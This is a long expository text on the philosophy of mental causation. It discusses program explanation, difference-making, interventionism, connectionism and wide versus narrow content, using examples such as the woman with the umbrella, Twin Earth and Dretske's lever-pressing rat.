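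Yates proposes that M can have a different role. The dispositions of a mechanism's parts ground the dispositions of the whole. A clock, for example, tends to keep time because of the way its gears turn one another. If a belief is part of a psychological mechanism, its disposition to interact with desires and other beliefs could help ground the person's disposition to take an umbrella. The same would be true of the husband, because his belief interacts with his other states in the same way, even though Q realises it. P and Q still ultimately ground all these dispositions, but they do so through the beliefs.

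This is the most promising way to give M causal powers of its own, provided that we define a belief only by how it interacts with other mental states. If the definition already includes a tendency to take umbrellas, the belief can't also ground that tendency. Even with the narrower definition, Kim could object that P grounds the belief's disposition and so indirectly causes everything the belief appears to cause. Beebee would rather give up the claim that functional properties are causally relevant. She argues that a mental event can still cause behaviour and that its mental properties can help to explain that behaviour.

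## Causal relevance without production

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had already suggested how functional properties could be causally relevant. In *Causation in the Philosophy of Mind* (1990), they conceded that a functional property such as M does not produce behaviour, since its realiser does, but argued that M can still belong in a correct causal explanation of what the woman does. They needed a test for causal relevance that some properties fail, because many of her properties are closely tied to the brain state that moves her hand, and most of those have nothing to do with her taking the umbrella.

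### The parcels and the ladder

M supervenes on P, and P is relevant, but it doesn't follow that M is relevant. Suppose a clerk puts two parcels on a weighing machine, one weighing 2 kilograms and the other 3, and the pointer moves to 5. The total weight and the ratio between the weights both supervene on the two individual weights, because neither can change unless at least one of those weights does. But only the total explains where the pointer stopped. Parcels of 4 and 6 kilograms have the same ratio and would have moved the pointer to 10. Parcels of 1 and 4 kilograms have a different ratio and would have moved it to 5.

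Having the right realiser isn't enough to make a property causally relevant either. Suppose a man's aluminium ladder touches a power line and the current kills him. He dies because the ladder conducts electricity, which it does because electrons can move freely through the metal. The same free electrons make the ladder opaque, but its opacity doesn't explain his death.

The ladder example is awkward for Kim's inheritance principle, according to which each instance of a functional property has all the causal powers of its realiser. The ladder's opacity and conductivity have the same realiser, so the principle implies that its opacity had the power to kill. Kim could reply that "opacity" and "conductivity" are two descriptions of a single property of this ladder, but he would then have to say why only "conductivity" explains the death.

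### The lift

Jackson and Pettit's own test works better. On this test, a property defined by a role is causally relevant to an effect if the effect would still have followed had something else filled the role. Suppose a lift has a safety device that stops it when more than ten people are on board, and it stops when twelve people get in. These particular people act on the device by pressing on the floor, and the fact that there are more than ten of them adds no further push. But that fact does explain why the lift stopped, because it would also have stopped for eleven people or for twelve different ones.

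This correctly implies that the ladder's conductivity was relevant to the man's death and its opacity wasn't. A wooden ladder soaked in salt water carries current by means of ions, and it could have killed him too. He would have survived with a dry fibreglass ladder, even one as opaque as the aluminium one.

M also passes, because the woman would still have taken her umbrella if her belief and desire had been realised by Q, as her husband's are. The meaning of the soprano's shriek fails, because the same words on a piece of paper would not have broken the glass. But the meaning of her words was relevant to why the neighbour turned down his radio, since he might well have done so if she had put a note through his door instead.

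Jackson and Pettit called explanations of this kind program explanations, by analogy with computers. A program ensures that a machine prints a certain result, although only the electrical events inside the machine produce it. In the same way, a property programs for an effect if its presence ensures that some property or other produces the effect.

*Program Explanation*, another paper Jackson and Pettit published in 1990, uses the example of a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule strikes the glass hard enough to break a bond. The temperature of the water doesn't strike anything, but at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit called a description of the molecule's path a process explanation. It describes exactly what happened, but someone who knew nothing else might think that the flask broke because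 of a freak collision. The program explanation cites the temperature instead, and shows that the flask would have cracked without that particular molecule.

They also stated when a property F is not efficacious in producing an effect. This is so if there is another property G that meets three conditions:

1. F helps to produce the effect only if G does.
2. F does not work by bringing G about, as one falling domino knocks over the next.
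3. F does not combine with G to produce the effect, as two people combine to push a car.

All three conditions hold if F is the water's temperature and G is the molecule's momentum. They also hold if F is M and G is P. The woman's belief and desire neither cause the neural state that moves her arm nor help that state move it. On this view, M is causally relevant to her taking the umbrella without being efficacious.

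### Whether relevance is enough

An obvious objection is that this lets content explain behaviour without causing anything. An epiphenomenalist could agree that the woman's having M ensures that something in her brain will move her hand. Anyone who hoped, as Dretske did, that beliefs make a causal difference to behaviour may feel that Jackson and Pettit have shown only that having a belief ensures that some neural state will cause the behaviour.

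They reply that the same reasoning would deny efficacy to every property above the level of fundamental physics. If a property had to be efficacious in this sense to explain anything, the properties that biologists and chemists cite would explain nothing either. Yet we accept the temperature of the water as a good explanation of why the flask cracked.

Block used a similar argument to reject the exclusion principle. Jackson and Pettit drew a milder conclusion. They could allow that only the most basic physical properties are efficacious, because in their view most good causal explanations don't cite efficacious properties. The belief's causal standing is then no worse than the temperature's, which is a gain, but this won't satisfy someone who thinks that neurons do move arms and wants to know whether beliefs do too. And if matter is infinitely divisible, there may be no efficacious properties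 on this account, although causal explanations would be as good as before.

Properties that are too specific also pass the test. If twelve people get into the lift and it stops, any other group of more than eleven would have stopped it too, so having more than eleven people on board passes. But that explanation is misleading, since eleven people would have been enough.

### Making a difference

Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, added the missing requirement. They also went further than Jackson and Pettit, because they identified causing an effect with making a difference to it. On their account, F makes a difference to G if and only if:

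(i) if F were present, G would be present; and

(ii) if F were absent, G would be absent.

Having more than eleven people in the lift fails condition (ii), because with one passenger fewer there would have been eleven, and the lift would still have stopped.

Their own example is a drug that cures patients at any dose of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes exactly 150 milligrams and recovers. "He took more than 50 milligrams" fails condition (i), because 100 milligrams is more than 50 and would not have cured him. "He took exactly 150 milligrams" fails condition (ii), because 200 milligrams would also have cured him. "He took at least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions.

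The philosopher David Lewis developed the standard theory for deciding whether G would be present if F were. We consider the possible situations in which F is present and check whether G is present in those most like the actual one. If F is actually present, Lewis counted only the actual situation. Condition (i) would then hold whenever F and G were both present, so it couldn't rule out "more than 50 milligrams". List and Menzies therefore counted situations that differ slightly from the actual one as equally close to it.

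Stephen Yablo had argued for much the same restriction in 1992. He thought that a cause should be proportional to its effect: it should include what the effect required and not much more. He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at all and only red things. It sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too, so Yablo thought that it pecked because the target was red. Kim's exclusion principle would instead make the crimson colour the cause and exclude the redness.

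Yablo supposed that a mental property is related to its physical realisers as red is to its shades. Philosophers call red a determinable and the shades its determinates. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that mental and physical properties don't meet the conditions for this relation. One condition is that determinates of the same determinable must be incompatible, as nothing can be both crimson and scarlet all over. The physical properties that underlie a mental property need not be incompatible. This is a problem for Yablo's account of how minds and brains are related, but not for proportionality itself. List and Menzies's two conditions serve the same purpose without relying on determinables, as they intended.

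### Two ways to believe that it is raining

To apply the two conditions to the umbrella example, suppose that the woman's brain can be in one of four relevant states, and that in each of them she wants to stay dry. States R1 and R2 realise the belief that it is raining, and D1 and D2 realise the belief that it is dry.

| Neural state | What she believes | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is raining | Takes the umbrella |
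| R2 | It is raining | Takes the umbrella |
| D1 | It is dry | Leaves the umbrella |
| D2 | It is dry | Leaves the umbrella |

This morning she is in R1. Suppose also that R2 is only slightly different from R1, so she could easily have been in R2, whereas D1 and D2 differ more from R1.

Her belief that it is raining meets both conditions. If she believed it, she would be in R1 or R2 and would take the umbrella. If she didn't, she would be in D1 or D2 and would leave it. R1 meets condition (i), since she takes the umbrella whenever she is in R1, but fails condition (ii), because without R1 she would have been in R2 and taken the umbrella anyway. So her belief, not the neural state that realises it, makes the difference to whether she takes the umbrella.

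One line of the table changes if the pathway from R2 to her arm is damaged, so that in R2 she believes that it is raining but leaves the umbrella in the stand. The belief then fails condition (i), because she would not take the umbrella in one of the two states that realise it. R1 passes both conditions, because without it she would have been in R2 and left the umbrella behind.

| | With it, would she take the umbrella? | Without it, would she leave the umbrella? | Does it make the difference? |
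|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, original table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R1, original table | Yes | No, she would be in R2 | No |
| Belief, R2 damaged | No, not in R2 | Yes | No |
| R1, R2 damaged | Yes | Yes | Yes |

List and Menzies called the original case downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. The case with the damaged pathway is an example of upwards exclusion, which Kim thought was universal. Which one occurs depends on how a particular brain works, so the question needs evidence from neuroscience and can't be settled from the concept of a cause alone.

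The belief and its realiser can also both make a difference. Suppose that in the damaged brain, R2 is further from the actual situation than minor variants of R1 are, but is still the nearest alternative to R1. The closest situations in which she believes that it is raining are then all R1 situations, so the belief passes condition (i) again, and R1 still passes. List and Menzies proved that both can make a difference, but only if the effect disappears in the nearest situations where something else realises the belief. They called such a causal relation realisation-sensitive.

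Much therefore depends on which situations count as close. Even with the original table, R1 would make a difference if D1 were the nearest alternative. List and Menzies have to justify the claim that something else would have realised the belief in P's absence, whereas Block had asked Kim to justify the opposite claim.

List and Menzies argued that we ordinarily expect causes to work under a range of circumstances. They used two of Lewis's examples. In one, someone is shot at point-blank range with a large bullet. The shot would kill the victim under almost any conditions, and we readily say that it caused the death. In the other, Lewis writes a letter that gets one candidate a job. A rival then takes a post in a distant city, marries someone she meets there, and has descendants who would otherwise not have existed. Their eventual deaths would not have happened without the letter, but we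 hesitate to say that the letter caused them, because the slightest change along the way would have broken the connection. List and Menzies suggested that sciences such as psychology likewise expect their causal claims to hold despite small changes in how the brain realises a mental state.

This plausibly describes what psychologists look for. But a causal relation could be sensitive to its realisers even if we expect it not to be, as they admit. In *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, Lawrence Shapiro shares their suspicion that Kim relied on a biased idea of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on whether a relation is sensitive to its realisers.

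### Monkeys, firing rates and finger movements

Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded from single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. Their program used average firing rates from these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with about one time in eight for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can give the same average, so an intention to reach for a particular piece of fruit can have many realisers at the level of individual neurons. Woodward brought this work into the debate, and List and Menzies used it to argue that a monkey reaches because of its intention and not because of the exact pattern of firing.

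But an average firing rate is also a neural property. If a monkey has a certain intention whenever its neurons have a certain average rate, then the rate passes the same test as the intention. The experiment favours a coarse property over a fine one, but that doesn't mean it favours a mental property over a physical one. To separate the intention from the rate, we would have to compare creatures in which different average rates realise the same intention, as P and Q may realise the same belief in the woman and her husband.

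The card machine has the same problem. Creasing the card for "it is raining" would not change the machine's output, but moving its holes from positions 1 and 3 would. Whether the card's meaning matters depends on which alternatives count as close. The meaning makes a difference if the nearest alternative is a card with other holes and another meaning, but not if it is the same card after the owners have changed its meaning. A person's beliefs seem closer to the first case. When the woman sees the hose, she stops believing that it is raining because her brain changes, not because an old symbol acquires a new meaning. Michael Rescorla has used tests of this kind to argue that content can be causally relevant even to computation.

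We also have to decide how finely to describe the effect. The woman might grip the handle slightly differently in R1 and R2. If so, a neuroscientist studying the angle of her thumb can be right that R1 makes the difference, and a friend who wonders why she took the umbrella can be right that her belief does.

This result is attractive, but Kim would say that it doesn't concern production, the kind of causation he meant, which he thought was "in many ways a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence". List and Menzies replied that he never explained what production is. They considered Woodward's suggestion that one event produces another if the second would follow the first under a wide range of conditions. But this isn't enough for production, because a man who takes a contraceptive pill will not get pregnant under any conditions, and the pill is not the reason.

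They are right that sufficiency isn't enough, and the example counts against the view that P causes the movement merely because it is sufficient for it. It is less clear that we should do without production. The loudness of the soprano's shriek broke the glass by delivering energy to it, and this seems to be more than a fact about what would have happened if she had whispered.

Yates raises a related objection. He grants for the sake of argument that the woman's having M makes a difference to what she does, but argues that it doesn't follow that M grounds her disposition to act that way, which is what he means by causal work. Dormitivity supports his objection because it meets both of List and Menzies's conditions but explains very little.

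Jackson and Pettit could accept this, since they never claimed that relevant properties produce the effect. "She believed that it was raining" is also more informative than "the pill was dormitive". If she believed that it was raining and wanted to keep the house and the washing dry, she would also have closed the skylight and brought in the washing. We could not infer this from the fact that she took an umbrella.

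### Changing a belief without changing anything else

Scientists usually find out whether one thing makes a difference to another by changing the first and observing the second. Woodward built his theory of causation on this practice. On his theory, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that overrides whatever normally sets X, affects Y only through X, and is not correlated with any other cause of Y. If doctors toss a coin to decide who gets a drug, they intervene on whether patients take it, since the toss affects recovery only through the drug.

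The restrictions are meant to rule out misleading correlations. For example, a barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If we keep the pressure constant and push the needle down by hand, we don't cause a storm.

Several philosophers have argued that Woodward's theory gives beliefs no causal role for this reason. To find out whether M moves the woman's hand, we must change M while keeping other possible causes of the movement constant, as we did with air pressure. P is one of those possible causes. But M supervenes on P, so M can't change while P stays the same. They conclude that no intervention on M is possible and that M causes nothing. If we change M and P together and then say that M moved the hand, we seem to make the same mistake as someone who changes the air pressure and concludes that the barometer caused the storm.

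Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what we should hold fixed. The parcels show why this is reasonable. We can't change their total weight while keeping both individual weights constant, but nobody concludes that the total has no effect on the pointer. Air pressure is different, because a barometer reading and the pressure are separate things, and one can change without the other. When one thing can't change without the other, our inability to separate them isn't evidence about which of them is a cause.

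*Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) states the point as a rule that an intervention on a higher-level variable need not leave its realiser unchanged. Telling the woman about the hose changes her belief about the weather and her neural state at the same time, and this counts as one intervention on her belief.

This answers the charge that an intervention on M is impossible. But if M and P change together, a single experiment cannot show which of them made the difference. Several experiments can provide better evidence. If moving the woman from R1 to R2 never affects whether she takes the umbrella, and moving her from either to D1 or D2 always does, we have good evidence that the belief, or something equally coarse, makes the difference. List and Menzies make a similar comparison, though Woodward says in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014) that his treatment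 differs from theirs in some respects.

George Bealer (2007), in *Mental Causation*, proposed a more demanding comparison. In his example, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment to troops who always obey the senior officer. To find out whose order the troops followed, we imagine each officer in turn shouting something else. The troops would still advance if the sergeant shouted "Retreat!" but not if the major did, so the major's order was the cause.

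Bealer applied this to a logic student who thinks that A and then infers that it is not the case that not-A. We first imagine the student having the same thought with a different neural event, and ask whether the inference still follows. We then imagine the same neural event with a different thought. The first case is just a change from R1 to R2. The second is much harder to construct, because if a brain state and its physical surroundings guarantee a particular thought, the same state in the same surroundings cannot occur with a different one. Bealer wanted his account to stay neutral on whether the connection is that strong. Gebharter and Sekatskaya also question whether supervenience has to be strict. If a physical state made a mental state only highly probable, we could sometimes change one while holding the other fixed, and the objection to Woodward would lose its main premise.

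### Beliefs in a network

Jackson and Pettit used their view to answer an argument that beliefs may not exist, which William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights, which store what the network learns. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to classify sixteen sentences as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit, which became strongly active for sentences the network classified as true, such as "dogs have fur", and stayed almost inactive for those it classified as false.

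Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network to judge whether sixteen sentences were true or false. No separate part of the network stored the information that dogs have fur, because every weight helped to store many of the sentences at once. When they trained a second network on the same sixteen sentences and one more, its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and they could find nothing the two had in common except that both gave the right answers.

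Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought this was incompatible with our everyday idea of a belief. When we say that the woman took her umbrella because she wanted to stay dry, and not because she wanted to return it to her colleague, we assume that she could have both desires while only one of them helped produce her behaviour. In the network, all the stored information seems to be involved in every answer. They concluded that if networks of this kind are the right model of human memory, beliefs do not exist.

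On Jackson and Pettit's view, the conclusion doesn't follow. The ladder's free electrons make it both opaque and electrically conductive, but only its conductivity was relevant to the man's death. Similarly, one set of weights can realise many beliefs, only some of which may be relevant to a particular answer. A belief's relevance depends on whether the network would still have accepted "dogs have fur" if different weights had stored that information. The second network suggests that it would, since it accepts the sentence with different weights. The two networks could be realising the same belief differently, so comparing their weights doesn't show that they share no belief.

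This is a good answer to the claim that a belief needs its own place in the mechanism, but it is less helpful when someone has two sufficient reasons and acts on only one. Both of the woman's desires pass Jackson and Pettit's test, since either would have led her to take the umbrella however her brain had realised it. List and Menzies's conditions can separate the desires if she would have left the umbrella without one of them but not without the other. List and Menzies set aside cases where either desire would have been enough by itself. In those cases neither desire makes a difference, although Davidson thought she might still have acted on only one.

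Someone may have two desires that are each a sufficient reason for what they did. If the brain has a separate state for each desire, we could tell which one they acted on by seeing which state set off the movement. But if the brain is like a network that stores both desires in the same weights, there may be no fact about which one they acted on. This would be a surprising discovery about reasons, though we would still have beliefs and desires.

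The network also makes it harder to test one belief at a time. Removing the information that dogs have fur would require altering weights that also help to store the other sentences, which might damage those too. How far a single belief can be changed without affecting others depends on the network, and researchers have begun to investigate this by altering the internal states of language models.

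## Contents that depend on the environment

Altering the internal states of a brain or a network can change what it represents. Hilary Putnam argued that surroundings could also matter, so that two people who were the same inside could mean different things if their surroundings differed.

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is a different compound, XYZ. At ordinary temperatures XYZ looks and tastes like water, and people on Twin Earth call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam compared what the word meant then to Oscar1, who lived on Earth, and to Oscar2, his exact duplicate on Twin Earth. They had the same feelings and the same thoughts running through their heads, yet Putnam held that Oscar1's word applied only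 to H2O and Oscar2's only to XYZ.

His reason was that when people point to a glass and say "this is water", they mean that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass. Scientists have to find out which liquids are the same. An English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have been wrong, though nobody at the time could have shown it.

Human bodies are mostly water, so strictly speaking Oscar could not have an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this difficulty. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same idea of both, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms, as it does for other English speakers. If people on Twin Earth had swapped the two words, his duplicate there would have meant beeches by "elm". Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

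Tyler Burge made a similar argument about beliefs. In his example, which *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws* discusses, Alfred thinks that the arthritis in his ankles has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. If Alfred had been internally the same but had lived among people who also used "arthritis" for other ailments, the belief he expressed in the same words would have been true, so it would have been a different belief.

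The woman with the umbrella also has a twin, who reaches for her own umbrella when XYZ hits her window. The woman on Earth believes water is falling, and her twin believes XYZ is falling. These are wide contents, because they depend partly on where the two women live. Narrow content depends only on what is inside them, so the two women share it.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, states what he calls the content causation problem as a conflict between three claims:

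1. Mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their contents.
2. The intrinsic properties of the brain do not determine those contents.
3. The brain causes behaviour by virtue of its intrinsic properties.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing could have whatever its surroundings. The first claim is common sense, and computational theories of mind build on it. Twin Earth supports the second, and so does the popular view that a state's content depends on what causes it. The third fits what neuroscientists know about how nerves make muscles contract. A vending machine illustrates the conflict. A coin's value depends on governments and banks, but the machine responds only to features such as the coin's size and shape.

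Kim could answer his exclusion argument by identifying the woman's belief with a neural property, but that would not solve this problem. If she and her twin have the same neural properties but different beliefs, their beliefs can't be identical with those properties.

Stich drew on Twin Earth for what he called the autonomy argument, which holds that psychologists should consider only properties that depend entirely on a person's current internal state. Believing that water is wet is not such a property, and neither is having played golf, since an exact copy of a golfer made this morning would have the same swing but would never have played.

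### Fodor's test for causal powers

In the 1980s Fodor responded by giving up the idea that the contents that matter in psychology are wide. He argued that scientists classify things by their causal powers, and that a difference in wide content is not a difference in causal powers. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* describes his example, in which every particle in the universe is an H-particle when Fodor's dime is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. Turning over the dime would change all the H-particles into T-particles, but they would behave as before. He thought it would be "mad" for physicists to use such categories.

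But scientists use some relational properties. A lump of rock is a planet only if it orbits a star, and Fodor agreed that being a planet matters in astronomy. So he needed a test that would allow properties like being a planet but rule out wide contents. *Content and Context* (Baker 1994) examines two tests that Fodor proposed.

The first test compares things in the same context. If the woman and her twin each ask for "water" at home, one gets H2O and the other gets XYZ because they are in different places. On Earth, both would get H2O. Fodor conceded that this test did not settle the question. Wherever they are, the woman is asking for water and her twin is asking for XYZ, so their behaviour still differs if we describe it by its content.

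He then added a second test:

A difference between two causes is not a difference in causal power if it is a conceptual truth that causes differing in that way have correspondingly different effects.

Wide contents seem to fail this test. Thoughts about water lead people to drill for water, and thoughts about XYZ lead them to drill for XYZ, but this difference follows from what we mean by acting on a thought about water, so we don't need an experiment to discover it.

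Stich objected that the test was too easy to pass. If water is President Bush's favourite drink, then thoughts about water lead to actions that concern Bush's favourite drink, and this is not a conceptual truth. Fodor replied by tightening the test to exclude any property that the actions have only because they concern water. A real causal connection would still pass. For example, if thinking about topology gives people headaches, we could not have discovered this by analysing the concept of topology.

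Baker argued that wide contents pass even the tighter test. Our word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. She imagined another community where the word that sounds like "jade" covers only jadeite. Two people who are exact duplicates, one in each community, appear on quiz shows. Neither knows that there are two minerals. Each sees a piece of nephrite and says, "The stone is jade." The contestant in our community is right and wins the grand prize, while the other is wrong and does not. Their beliefs have different contents, and no conceptual truth connects either content with winning a prize.

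It is less clear that the difference in their beliefs explains the difference in their outcomes. If the second contestant had just arrived on the first show, she would have given the same answer, and the host would probably have given her the prize. Her belief would still have been about jadeite, and therefore false, but the host would have judged her answer by the local use of the word. One could say that she had won through a misunderstanding, but the applause would still have depended on what the host took her to mean.

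Fodor could try to use this point by returning to his first test. Baker replies that any version of that test strict enough to exclude wide contents would exclude every other relational property too. A lump of rock drifting between the stars is not a planet, but if something put it into a planet's orbit, it would move just as the planet does. Fodor therefore can't reject wide contents on this ground and still accept the property of being a planet. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) also argues that he interpreted his second test inconsistently and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he wanted.

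List and Menzies's account of difference-making suggests another way to defend wide content. If the woman had not believed that water was falling, she would most likely have believed that it was dry and left her umbrella behind. The possibility that she believed XYZ was falling is far more remote, since she would have to have lived on another planet. Her wide belief therefore makes a difference to what she does. This preserves the everyday claim that she took the umbrella because of what she believed, provided that "because" doesn't have to mean that the content produced the movement.

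Those who rely on narrow content also have to explain what it is. Fodor treated it as a rule that gives a belief's truth condition for each environment. Under the rule that the woman and her twin share, their belief is true on Earth if water is falling and on Twin Earth if XYZ is falling. Others have identified narrow content with the part of a state's causal role that lies inside the head. Uriah Kriegel, whom O'Brien quotes, objected that someone who thinks of an apple is thinking about a fruit, not a rule or a role.

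Before he abandoned narrow content in the 1990s, Fodor could say that content causes behaviour, but only by changing what counts as content. We ordinarily say that the woman took her umbrella because of a belief about rain, but the content she shares with her twin is not yet about rain. Still, *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* defends narrow content in a footnote as intuitively plausible. Our thoughts seem to stay the same wherever we are, and it is hard to believe that we could fail to know what we are thinking, as we might if the contents of our thoughts depended on undiscovered chemistry.

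### Why the rat presses the lever

Dretske kept wide content but changed what it was supposed to explain. On his view, behaviour is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. The triggering cause is what sets the process off, and what Dretske called the structuring cause is what makes C cause M rather than some other movement. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he gave the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and the program are why it has that effect.

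*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) describes a stranger case, in which a friend's garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The rising temperature bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. This explains what triggers the door, but a visitor would also want to know why anyone connected a thermostat to it. Perhaps the friend wanted the dog to be able to go out in warm weather.

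For a rat in a cage with a light and a lever, the structuring cause is a process of learning:

1. Whenever the light comes on, the rat's brain goes into state C. Dretske said that C indicates the light, much as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of good growth. At this stage C does not make the rat press the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing.
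3. After enough repetitions, C comes to cause pressing. The rat has many other internal states, but C is the one that gains control of the paw, because C goes with the light and the food is available only when the light is on.
4. C now has the function of indicating the light. In Dretske's view, it therefore represents that the light is on and is a simple kind of belief.

Lockery and Stich compared this with findings on the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to touches on different parts of the siphon. Repeatedly activating one of them while shocking the slug's tail strengthens that neuron's connection to the motor neuron, but not the connections of neurons that weren't paired with the shock. This learning is simpler than the rat's, but in both cases which connection changes depends on what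 the internal state indicates.

Dretske could accept that the intrinsic properties of C make the rat's paw move. But a description of every neuron involved would not explain why this rat presses the lever when the light comes on and its identical twin does not. To explain that, we need to know how each was trained. On this view, content and neurons don't compete, because they explain different things.

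An obvious objection is that past training can't cause a paw to move today. Ludwig imagined someone who had existed for only five minutes. We would still explain this person's actions by citing reasons, although the person would have no history of learning. Ludwig also doubted that we are asking about the distant past when we ask why someone opened a window.

Dretske's distinction gives him an answer to the first part of this. The training produced a connection that still exists and is why C causes pressing, so the training does not have to act on the paw now. Similarly, a programmer's work can explain why the cursor follows the mouse even if she died years ago. But Dretske still has to deny that the five-minute-old person has beliefs. Many critics also had a different complaint, which *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes. Dretske had explained why states of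 one type cause movements of another type, but these critics wanted to know what content contributes each time a state causes a movement.

Ludwig found a deeper problem in the order of events. On Dretske's account, C represents the light only after it has come to cause pressing, so representing the light can't be why C came to cause pressing. That happened because C had indicated the light during training. A defender might say that the content at least points to this earlier fact. Ludwig replied that this doesn't make the content a cause, and that we could simply cite the earlier fact. Accepting this defence would also mean conceding more than Dretske wanted to, since according to *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), Dretske agreed with Davidson that reasons explain behaviour by causing it.

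The rat is also a poor model of how people act on their beliefs. A belief can lead to different actions depending on the person's other beliefs and desires, as Davidson remarked. Learning to press a lever connects a state with one kind of movement, and Ludwig doubted that similar training could give a state such a flexible role.

Lockery and Stich thought the contents that Dretske's theory assigns were too crude. A bird that eats foul-tasting monarch butterflies learns to avoid them, and then also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. The internal state that makes the bird turn away indicates foul-tasting monarchs, monarchs in general, and butterflies of either species. If it represents only the foul-tasting monarchs, because the bird learned from those, it represents a difference that the bird can't detect. If it represents everything that triggers it, the bird can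 never be mistaken. But people can believe that a butterfly is a monarch and be wrong. Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske had found a useful way to explain animal behaviour, but not an account of human beliefs.

Dretske's theory therefore revises the everyday claim considerably. On this theory, the woman's belief explains why her brain is wired so that a certain state moves her hand. If Ludwig is right, even this explanation depends on what the state indicated before it became a belief.

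### Contents that resemble what they represent

O'Brien thought that Dretske had misunderstood his favourite example, the thermostat. Its metal strip bends as the temperature changes, and Dretske said that engineers use the strip because it indicates the temperature. O'Brien pointed out that a strip that warmed without bending would also be affected by the temperature, but it would be useless. Engineers need a strip whose curvature rises and falls with the temperature. The heating would still come on at the right times if the curvature matched the temperature by coincidence.

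He proposed that mental states get their contents in a similar way, from what he called second-order resemblance. The relations among a set of vehicles mirror the relations among the things they represent, although the vehicles need not look like those things. For example, the strip's curves form a series from slight to sharp that mirrors the series of temperatures from cold to hot.

Resemblance theories went out of fashion for several reasons. A duke resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he does not represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both equally, but it seems to be a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Second-order resemblance is even less selective, because the curves of the strip also match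 the heights of children standing in order of size.

O'Brien answered that nothing represents anything until some system uses it. The thermostat uses its strip to control the heating in response to the air around it, so the strip represents the temperature of that air and not the heights of children. The resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature of the strip represents.

O'Brien hoped that this would let content cause behaviour, since a vehicle's shape is intrinsic to it and can affect what a system does. But whether the shape matches anything also depends on the world. A strip with a given curve closes the circuit whether or not the room is cold. The match explains the system's success in turning the heating on when people need it. Similarly, a walker with a map of the wrong town may follow the marked route turn by turn but never reach the station. O'Brien left open whether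 his proposal would work for anything as complex as a human mind.

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defended a similar view by separating what a system does from whether it succeeds. As Bernache (2025) explains in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, they applied Woodward's theory of interventions. Altering an internal map may change how the system acts, but the system can still succeed if we alter the surroundings to match. They concluded that the similarity between the map and the surroundings is causally relevant to success. Bernache objects that the same is true of parts that represent nothing. A cyclist who fits narrow tyres will get stuck on sand but ride well on tarmac, and we don't conclude that the tyres represent the road.

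### Whether the brain's structure depends on its surroundings

The third claim, that the brain causes behaviour by its intrinsic properties, is often taken for granted. Figdor (2008) argues in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought* that we have no good scientific reason to assume that all the structural properties that matter to thinking are intrinsic.

Figdor's first argument comes from chemistry. R. G. Woolley suggested that a molecule has a definite shape only because it interacts with its surroundings. Students learn instead to picture a molecule as balls joined by sticks, with a shape it would keep if nothing else existed. Woolley argued in 1978 that this picture conflicts with quantum mechanics. It gives two carbon nuclei in a molecule different fixed positions, so they can differ in how they move, and quantum mechanics does not allow identical particles to differ in this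 way. Chemists had not settled the question when Figdor wrote, but she needed only the possibility that a property as important as molecular structure is not intrinsic.

She also observed that neuroscientists don't identify parts of the brain by anatomy alone. For example, they named the fusiform face area after the faces it responds to. If they have to classify brain states partly by what those states do in the world, two physically identical brains might be in different states.

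Figdor questioned even the seemingly obvious assumption that such brains would still cause the same movements. She considered molecules that are mirror images of each other. Their parts are the same and have the same internal arrangement, yet by her account one form of the drug ketamine is an anaesthetic and the other is a stimulant. She argued that being left-handed or right-handed is not intrinsic, because it depends on the space that a thing is in. For example, sliding and turning the letters b and d on a page will never make them coincide, but they will coincide if one is lifted off the page and flipped over.

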